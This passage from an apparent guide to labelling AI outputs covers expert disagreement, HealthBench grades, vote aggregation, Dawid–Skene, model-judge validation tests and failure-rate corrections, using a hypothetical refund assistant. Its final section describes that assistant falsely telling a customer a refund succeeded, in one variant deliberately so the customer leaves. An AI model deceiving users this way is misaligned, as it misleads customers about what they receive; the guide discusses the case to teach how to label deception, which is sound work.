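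The shop can also ask the specialists why they differed. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, did this for each disagreement. At first, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment, and annotators often accepted the other reading as valid. Some annotators may have been reluctant to call a colleague wrong, so the shop should keep the original labels whatever the specialists say afterwards.

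### HealthBench and its disputed grades

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, in 2025. Its graders use written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. A physician reads a conversation, the AI's response and one criterion, then records whether the response meets it. OpenAI had more than one physician grade the same cases so that it could compare an automatic grader with them.

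*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one of 34 criteria. The physicians recorded "met" in 77% of judgements and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

To find out what drives the labels, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and split the variance of these numbers into three parts:

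| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some physicians say "met" more often than others | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Responses meet some criteria more often than others | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of a variance gives a typical distance from the average. Individual physicians' rates of saying "met" therefore typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and the rates for individual criteria by about 17 points.

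Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in the physicians' judgement by treating the whole residual as noise. Their calculation has no separate term for the case, so the residual also includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses. The dispute rate can be used to correct roughly for this. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, and with labels of 0 and 1, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. Subtracting the 0.004 attributed to physicians leaves about 0.106, or roughly 70% of the residual. The other 30% or so reflects real differences between responses. The disagreement is still large, since the same figures imply a Krippendorff's alpha of just under 0.4.

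#### Would better raters help?

Given the 2.4%, OpenAI would probably have gained little by replacing its harshest and most lenient physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlier physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no benefit from having physicians grade within their own specialty, although they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

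But the physician share measures only how much physicians differ in leniency. A physician who said "met" at random 77% of the time would look average and would add only to the residual. The 2.4% therefore doesn't show that the physicians were equally careful, or that training and more time would be useless. Finding out would require giving physicians the same case twice, which HealthBench didn't do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual.

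#### Would better criteria help?

The choice of criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in the labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but physicians disagree about nearly all of them, so rewriting the few most disputed criteria would reduce disagreement only slightly. Criteria that called for more value judgements produced slightly more disputes.

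This comparison covers only the 34 criteria that OpenAI used, so it can't show what much more explicit wording would achieve. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, suggests that explicit wording could help. Two groups of physicians judged whether answers met criteria in the same 82,500 cases. Where agreement was low, the answer was often plausible but left something implicit, such as a follow-up plan or the point at which a patient needs emergency care. A rule on whether implied points count would probably settle many of these disputes.

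#### Missing context and medical ambiguity

For 8,526 of the HealthBench cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity multiplied them by 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a large effect is unlikely. Ambiguity need not cause a dispute, because two physicians who both know that the evidence is uncertain can easily agree on whether an answer conveys that uncertainty.

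Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing context modest because it explains only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. But if filling the gaps brought the third group's dispute rate down to 13.2%, disputes across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That estimate is optimistic because conversations with gaps may also differ from the others in other ways. Some criteria also test whether the AI asks for the missing context, so they would no longer work if it were supplied. The refund shop doesn't have this problem when the gap is in its own records, so it should make sure that specialists can see every photo and delivery notice before it hires more specialists.

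#### What two votes can't show

In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physician graders. When the two disagree, their labels don't show whether most physicians would take the same side.

Suppose a share *p* of all physicians would say that a response meets a criterion. Two physicians chosen at random will then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If physicians are evenly divided, two of them will still agree half the time. If 90% would give the same answer, two of them will disagree 18% of the time.

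Very different situations can therefore produce the same dispute rate. HealthBench's 22.5% would arise if about 13% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A few more votes per case would usually reveal a clear majority in the first situation, but not in the second, where physicians are evenly split on every disputed case. Telling the two situations apart takes a sample of cases with perhaps ten graders each.

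### Turning votes into one label

The shop asks a third specialist, C, to label all 200 January transcripts without seeing the other labels. All three specialists say failure on 17 transcripts, two do on 12, one does on 19, and nobody does on 152. The failure rate depends on how the shop combines the votes:

| Rule for the final label | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure only if all three say so | 17 | 8.5% |
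| Majority vote | 29 | 14.5% |
| Failure if anyone says so | 48 | 24.0% |

The shop's launch limit is 15%, so the assistant launches under the first two rules but not under the third.

A majority vote works well when raters occasionally miss failures or flag good outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If raters mostly miss failures, as the first-pass raters did in Cecil and Freedman's study, it is better to label an output a failure when any rater objects. Requiring every rater to object suits cases where wrongly labelling an output a failure would do more harm than missing one.

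Results under the "anyone" and "all" rules also depend on the number of raters. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable transcripts, and these errors are independent, 14% of acceptable transcripts will get at least one objection with three raters and 23% with five. A company that adds raters will therefore measure a higher failure rate under the "anyone" rule even if its assistant hasn't changed.

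The shop could instead use adjudication, in which another person rereads the disputed transcripts and decides. An adjudicator can look up a delivery date or notice a gap in the rule, which a vote can't do. But adjudicators also disagree with each other, and they usually don't see transcripts that everyone mislabelled.

The shop could also record the vote, such as "two of three", instead of "failure". The average share of failure votes is 15.7%, which is the average of the three specialists' own failure rates. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping every vote in a medical benchmark lets readers distinguish an AI that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. But the shop still has to decide yes or no on a refund. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had the same problem, because they needed a single label for later work even for items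 they thought were truly ambiguous.

### Dawid and Skene's model of rater error

A majority vote gives a careful specialist and a careless one equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed weighting specialists by their accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their original problem as estimating patients' true responses from the recorded answers.

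With two labels, the method estimates the prevalence of failures and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. (With more labels, each rater has a full table of how often they give each label when another is correct, called a confusion matrix.) It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
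3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each transcript is a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities in place of the first guess, until the figures stop changing.

The majority vote marks 29 of the January transcripts as failures. Specialists A and C each caught 26 of them (90%), and B caught 23 (79%). These figures are too high, because each specialist's vote helped decide what counted as a failure. Once the calculation converges, the estimates fall to 86% for A and C and 74% for B. Estimated specificity is 98% for A and 96% for B and C, and the estimated prevalence of failures is 15.5%.

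Now take a transcript that only A calls a failure. If it really is a failure, then A caught it while B and C missed it. If it is acceptable, then A raised a false alarm while B and C were right. The two probabilities are

failure: 0.155 × 0.863 × 0.256 × 0.145 ≈ 0.005

acceptable: 0.845 × 0.019 × 0.959 × 0.956 ≈ 0.015

The chance that the transcript is a failure is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.015), or about 25%. The same calculation for every combination of votes gives:

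| Who says failure | Transcripts | Chance of a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 17 | Over 99% |
| A and C | 6 | 98% |
| A and B | 3 | 96% |
| B and C | 3 | 90% |
| Only A | 4 | 25% |
| Only C | 8 | 12% |
| Only B | 7 | 7% |
| Nobody | 152 | 0.1% |

If the shop counts every output with a failure probability above 50% as a failure, it gets the same 29 failures as a majority vote. But adding up the probabilities gives about 31 failures, or 15.5%, which is just over the launch limit. The difference comes mainly from the lone objections, a few of which are probably right. Based on the table, an adjudicator's time would be best used on A's lone objections, which are more than three times as likely to be right as B's.

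These results depend on the assumption that the raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. If all three specialists worked from last year's policy, they would give the same wrong labels, and the method would rate them as highly accurate. The assumption also fails when some transcripts are harder than others, because everyone is more likely to be wrong about a confusing one. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model does not account for difficulty.

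*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that shared errors can severely limit any method of combining votes. Nine language models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by the design effect formula, the nine votes carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes, even with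 access to the correct answers.

Dawid and Skene's method also needs enough raters and items. With two raters, many combinations of prevalence and accuracy fit the votes equally well, so the shop couldn't have used it on the first two specialists' labels alone. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it with two language models as the raters, but used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates. *AGORA* (2026) reports that the method needs several times as many items as a newer method to reach the same accuracy. Any bias that all the raters share still affects the newer method's results.

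### An adjudication from start to finish

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested whether an AI system could answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for years. They wrote five questions for each of 100 patients at a Munich hospital. One type of question asks whether a patient qualifies for CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells. Such a question gets its reference answer in these steps:

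1. Two of four oncologists read the patient's record separately, up to a fixed date. If documents conflict, the most recent one counts. Each oncologist enters an answer, or abstains if the record doesn't clearly support one.
2. If the two answers match, they become the reference. If both oncologists abstain, the question leaves the study.
3. In all other cases, a senior haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) sees both responses side by side, with any notes on the evidence, and checks the record. The haematologist can adopt either answer, write a new one or abstain, which also removes the question.
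4. If both oncologists gave an answer, the haematologist records why the answers differed.

Nobody saw any of the AI system's answers during this work. Of the 500 questions, 326 had matching answers, 143 got a reference answer from the haematologist, and 31 left the study. The 143 disputes had these causes:

| Haematologist's classification | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answers meant the same thing | 56 |
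| One oncologist made an error that would not affect a clinical decision | 52 |
| The oncologists reached different conclusions that would affect treatment | 12 |
| The question or evidence was ambiguous | 10 |
| One oncologist had abstained | 8 |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 5 |

In 61 of the 143 disputes, the oncologists didn't substantively disagree. A stricter answer form might have prevented many of these. The categories help less in choosing other remedies, because they partly sort disputes by their consequences. The 12 serious disagreements could be slips or differences of opinion, and "ambiguous" covers both an unclear question and an incomplete record.

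One haematologist, who had also drafted the questions and trained the oncologists, settled all 143 answers, about 30% of the final set. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently reviewed these decisions. The shop could check its own adjudicator by having a second one settle a random sample of its disputes.

The reference answers also contained errors. In one run, the AI system's answers differed from the reference on 115 of 469 questions. The haematologist reviewed all 115 and judged that both answers were defensible in 39 and that the AI was right and the reference wrong in 11. Only 57 were clear errors by the AI (12.2% of all questions). The haematologist knew how the system had performed, which could have influenced these verdicts, but another oncologist reclassified 46 of the 115 without seeing them and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67).

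As in Saukkoriipi and colleagues' study, the review covered only answers that had counted against the AI, so it could raise the AI's score but not lower it.

### The bias from dropping hard items

The 31 questions excluded from the myeloma study's original 500 all came from its two harder groups. The study began with 200 simple lookups, 200 questions that required comparing documents over time, and 100 that required applying several criteria. It excluded 21 of the second group and 10 of the third. The AI system agreed with the reference on 86.1% of the lookups, 79.5% of the second group and 65.1% of the third, so the exclusions tended to raise its score.

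The effect was probably small. If the system had done as well on the 31 missing questions as on others of the same type, its overall score would have fallen from 79.6% to 79.3%. If it had got them all wrong, the score would have been about 75%.

However, the exclusions also removed a test of whether a system can recognise when the record doesn't clearly support an answer. Both oncologists had abstained on 29 of the 31 excluded questions, in most cases presumably for that reason. On these questions, the study's score can't distinguish a system that reports the lack of support, as it should, from one that invents an answer. Moll and colleagues could have kept the questions with "the record does not say" as the reference answer wherever the haematologist agreed.

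Dropping every disputed item has a much larger effect. If the shop kept only the January transcripts on which all three specialists agreed, the failure rate would be 10.1% (17 of 169) instead of the 14.5% found by majority vote.

Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, report results both ways. Their program watches videos of patients and reports which of eight movement disorders each one has. Five experts rated the children in the study, and the researchers kept several versions of the labels instead of forcing a single consensus. They scored the program by the overlap between its list of disorders and the experts' list, where 1 is a perfect match. On the seven children in the final test, the score was 0.633 with all the labels and 0.786 with only those on which the experts agreed more clearly. Cif and colleagues take this as a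 sign that the program's success didn't depend on unreliable labels. That is reasonable, but a clinic will also see the unclear cases, so 0.633 is the better guide to what it should expect. (Seven children are too few for either figure to be precise.)

### Items with more than one reasonable label

Sometimes a single rater can see that two labels are both reasonable. The specialist who finds "as I have already explained twice" curt may accept that someone else could call it insulting. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting ratings in such cases. In a "forced choice", the rater must pick one label, and in a "response set", the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

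Forced choice loses information. Suppose many specialists read two transcripts, and those who find both labels reasonable choose between them by coin toss:

| | Only "failure" is reasonable | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Transcript Y | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% |

X and Y get identical forced-choice votes, but half of the specialists think "failure" is a reasonable label for X and only 35% think so for Y. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless raters have a rule for what to do when more than one label fits.

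The lost information matters when a company uses the labels to choose a model judge. Take 100 transcripts, of which 70 are clearly acceptable, 15 are clearly failures and 15 could reasonably be either. The specialists have to choose, and they give all 15 unclear ones the benefit of the doubt. The shop then compares two judges:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clear transcripts labelled correctly | 80 of 85 | 85 of 85 |
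| Label for the 15 unclear ones | Acceptable | Failure |
| Matches with the specialists' single labels | 95 | 85 |
| Correct decisions if the shop wants to review anything that could be a failure | 80 | 100 |

The shop would pick P for its higher agreement with the specialists, although Q is better at the job. P scores well because it resolves doubtful cases as the specialists do, but the shop wants those cases resolved the other way.

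Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. In the published version, which covers nine language models, they report that forced-choice labels could lead to a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on the toxicity task when measured against response sets but came second to last under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, but its decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

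These results depend on a simulation because the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they varied this rate over the range they had measured in the language models. The choice of judge got worse as the assumed rate rose, though on some tasks the ranking didn't change at all. The study shows that using a single label can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

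Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to tell raters what to do when several labels fit, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small sample. In the paper's experiments, about 100 items worked almost as well as full data. A team that can't collect new labels should at least compare the judge with the spread of human votes instead of a single label.

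The refund shop could add an "either label is reasonable" option to version 1.1 of its rule. Specialists might overuse it to avoid hard decisions, so they should have to write a sentence defending each label. As with the June disputes, nobody needs to settle these transcripts if the failure rate stays below 15% even when they all count as failures.

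## Extending expert labels with a model judge

The refund assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, and the shop's specialists have time to read about 200 of them. A model judge could label all 10,000 overnight. Before relying on it, the shop needs to know whether the judge's labels are about as good as a specialist's, and how to allow for its errors.

### How well judges agree with experts

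People who validate a judge usually report how often it agrees with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. It compared the results of those that reported the same measure.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
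| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These ranges mix different tasks and different reference labels, so they are a poor guide to how a particular judge will do. The choice of measure matters too, since one study's raw agreement of 0.80 came with a kappa of only 0.59. The items matter as well. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, and 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. (The table leaves out the 0.24.)

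The choice of reference can matter even more. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked GPT-4 and four medical experts to pick the better summary in each of 246 pairs of medical summaries, or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time. Li and colleagues report that it agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

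The gap is large because the four experts rarely all agreed. They gave the same verdict on about 19% of pairs, so on the other 81%, at least two of the three possible verdicts counted as right. If every expert judged every pair, a judge that picked verdicts at random would match at least one expert about 60% of the time. This reference would inflate a newer model's score just as much as GPT-4's.

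### The alternative annotator test

Since experts disagree with each other, the shop can't expect a judge to agree with all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer standard, which is whether the judge fits in with a group of raters as well as its own members do. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

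1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent rater.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the absent rater's, and how often the absent rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Choose a margin, ε, for how much worse the judge may be, given that it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
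4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the absent rater's figure minus ε. If it is, the judge beats that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

For example, specialists A and B and the judge might label a transcript a failure while specialist C labels it acceptable. When C is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining specialists and C agrees with neither, so the judge does better than C. When A is left out, the judge and A both agree with B but not C, so they tie.

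Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On two of the datasets, no model passed with a basic prompt. Results also varied within one dataset of skin lesion photographs, where every model passed on questions about colour but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The models are old, but the shop should still test its judge on each clause of the refund rule, because a judge that spots wrong amounts may be poor at recognising insults.

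The standard version of the test can give a badly wrong result when failures are rare. Suppose the judge is a program that marks every transcript acceptable. The table shows steps 1 and 2 applied to the labels that the three specialists gave the 200 January transcripts.

| Absent specialist | Program at least as good | Specialist at least as good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.5% | 98.0% | 6.5 points |
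| B | 91.5% | 96.5% | 5.0 points |
| C | 91.5% | 96.0% | 4.5 points |

The program does worse than the absent specialist only on the 17 transcripts that all three specialists marked as failures. The gaps are far below the 20-point margin for experts, so the program beats all three specialists and passes without finding any failures. It would not pass with a 10-point margin. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, which the shop would need here.

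### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with particular people, so the same people have to label all the items. That is often impossible. Crowd workers may label only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone:

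1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. On each item, replace one of the three labels at random with the judge's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the rounds.

With three labels per item, the default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The January labels have an alpha of 0.61, so the margin is about 0.04. Replacing one label per transcript with "acceptable" would reduce alpha by about 0.35, to about 0.26, so the program that never finds a failure is far from passing this test.

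Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of the 201 combinations they tried, 71 (35%) passed, or 95 (47%) if each model used its best prompting method. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on the Loneliness dataset, where the human raters agreed very closely (alpha 0.90). About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

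They also ran simulations in which they knew the right labels. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They could make a similar check on one of the real datasets, a set of images with established labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on those images, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

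The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a judge that labels at random can pass the test if human alpha is below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Why a judge that passes can still be wrong

These tests establish whether a judge could take the place of another specialist from the same group. This is a weaker standard than correctness, because the tests don't check labels against the right answers. For example, if the specialists were using an outdated policy, a judge using the same policy would pass, while one using the current policy could fail.

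Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicts the raters' majority vote gets a perfect score on their test. The majority vote is a good target when most raters are right, as on the images, where the average person was 94% accurate, but a bad one when most raters miss the errors, as the first-pass raters did in Cecil and Freedman's study.

The judge may also share blind spots with the model it is judging. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT model may give high marks to GPT-written text that contains errors, because both models have the same gaps in knowledge. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels reveals this problem only if the humans caught the errors.

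A judge that agrees with the raters as a whole can also disagree with some groups of them. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of chatbot conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Correcting the judge's failure rate

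Even a judge that passes can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose the judge flags 12% of the month's conversations as failures. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some real failures. If π is the true failure rate, then

flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the failures the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Collecting the terms with π gives

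flag rate = (1 − specificity) + π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. (They treat success as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the specificity here.)

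If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.92, the corrected failure rate is

(0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.62 = 6.5%

In 10,000 conversations, that means about 645 failures. The judge catches 452 of them and wrongly flags another 748 conversations, which adds up to its 1,200 flags. The correction gives the shop a better total, but it doesn't identify the 748 false flags or the 193 missed failures. Someone still has to read the flagged transcripts before acting on them.

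If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the corrected failure rate is 0.07 / 0.65, or 10.8%. This three-point difference in specificity changes the corrected rate by more than four points, because most conversations are acceptable.

The shop has to estimate the specificity from its specialists' labels, and a small sample can't distinguish 0.92 from 0.95. If the judge passes 92 of 100 transcripts that a specialist found acceptable, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 0.85 to 0.96. The corrected failure rate is 12% at a specificity of 0.96 and zero at 0.88, and below 0.88 the formula gives a negative number. Estimating the specificity to within 1.5 percentage points would take about 1,250 acceptable transcripts.

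Leaving the flag rate uncorrected is no safer. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. With this judge, an assistant that fails on 5% of conversations has a flag rate of 11%, and one that fails on 30% has a flag rate of 27%, so the measured gap between them is about 16 points instead of 25.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It measures the error in the judge's rate on a labelled sample and subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs.

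Suppose a specialist reads 200 conversations drawn at random from the month and finds 13 failures (6.5%). The judge flagged 26 of the same 200 (13%), including nine of the 13 failures, so its flag rate was 6.5 percentage points too high. It flagged 12% of the month's other conversations, so the corrected failure rate is 12% − 6.5% = 5.5%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 4.8% from the same data, which looks like a serious disagreement. But both methods can be written as an adjustment to the specialist's own figure:

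estimate = specialist's rate on the sample + w × (judge's flag rate on the rest − judge's flag rate on the sample)

The judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample had slightly more failures than usual. The weight *w* determines how much to adjust the estimate for this difference. PPI uses a weight of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen uses 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is about 1.7 here. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

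*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. The margins of error below use formulas from that paper and from Lee and colleagues, with 200 labelled conversations and 10,000 others. They are approximate because the sample contains only 13 failures. The last column is for a much better judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.99.

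| Method | Weight | Estimate | Margin of error | Margin with the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's labels alone | 0 | 6.5% | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.35 | 6.2% | ±3.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 5.5% | ±4.2 points | ±1.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.7 | 4.8% | ±6.5 points | ±1.7 points |

With the original judge, Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are both less precise than ignoring the judge. PPI++ improves precision only as much as having the specialist read about 55 more conversations would. With the better judge, the specialist's same 200 labels give as much precision as nearly 1,000 would without a judge. Since ten thousand labels from a weaker judge can add very little, the shop should work out the gain before paying for them.

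Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, but their proof assumes that the labelled conversations are a random sample of the ones being measured. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled and measured conversations, so the shop could use a labelled sample with extra failures in it, or apply January's labels to a month with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under this kind of change, while existing alternatives can become biased. The assumption can still fail if the new assistant makes subtler mistakes than the old one, because the judge's sensitivity will fall and the shop couldn't detect this from January's labels.

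Every method in the table treats the specialist's label as the truth. The corrected rate therefore estimates what the specialist would have found by reading all of the month's conversations, and it leaves out failures the specialist tends to miss. Lee and colleagues also assume that people have already settled any disagreements, so indeterminate transcripts need a final label before the calculation starts. The shop would have to measure the judge's errors again after any change to the judge's prompt, because a prompt change can alter labels as much as it did for Beesetty's failure categories.

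### Reusing one calibration for several models

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the assistant being tested, the shop can measure them once and use them for every assistant. This saves a lot of expert time, but Fiedler shows that it can lead to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

Suppose the shop measures the judge on the old assistant's conversations, and the old assistant's corrected failure rate is 6.5%. The new assistant fails on only 4%, but it writes long apologies that the judge tends to misclassify as admissions of error. The judge's specificity is therefore 0.87 on the new assistant's conversations instead of 0.92, and it flags 15.3% of them. Using the old specificity, the shop calculates a failure rate of 11.7% and rejects the better assistant. The flag rates already made the new assistant look worse by 3.3 points, and the correction widens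 that false gap to 5.3 points.

The stretching comes from dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to real failures. The lower *J* is, the more the formula magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models.

Fiedler found a reversal like this with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two model judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used the answer key on a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors, then estimated the difference between the two models' accuracy on the rest. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

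| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

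Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. With Qwen 2.5's calibration, the formula treated the extra rejections as evidence that Gemma 3 was less accurate. Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because *J* for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ correctly identified the more accurate model but overstated its lead.

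These judges had a harder task than most because they couldn't see the final answers, and the other subjects Fiedler tested gave less extreme results. But the shared calibration also gave wrong results in maths, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in *J* between them were small enough to be chance. Gemma 3 was ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared calibration put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate calibrations put it behind by less than a point, with intervals that included the true difference.

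Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration, but the maths result shows that sharing one can be unsafe even without a clear difference. Checking also requires expert labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. The shop should therefore have its specialists label a random sample of each assistant's conversations. If the results still don't show which assistant is better, the shop should report that instead of looking for a correction that favours one of them.

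## Labelling deception, cheating and harmful answers

In transcript 83, a customer returns a faulty kettle six days after delivery. The refund assistant calls the payment system and gets an error, then tells the customer that the refund has gone through. This is a failure under clause (c) of version 1.0 of the refund rule, which covers false statements that could change what the customer receives. A specialist can check the statement against the order database.

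A manager might also want to know whether the assistant lied. Clause (c) can't answer that, because it is a behavioural rule, which depends only on what the assistant said and whether it was true. A rule about lying is intentional, because it depends on what the assistant knew. The two rules can give the same transcript different labels:

| What else the record shows | Rule: "the statement was false" | Rule: "the assistant knew it was false" |
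|---|---|---|
| The assistant's written reasoning mistakes the error code for a confirmation. | Failure | Acceptable |
| The reasoning notes that the payment failed and plans to say otherwise so that the customer leaves. | Failure | Failure |
| The assistant's reasoning is not visible. | Failure | Cannot be judged |
| A tester instructed the assistant to report success whatever happened. | Failure | Disputed |

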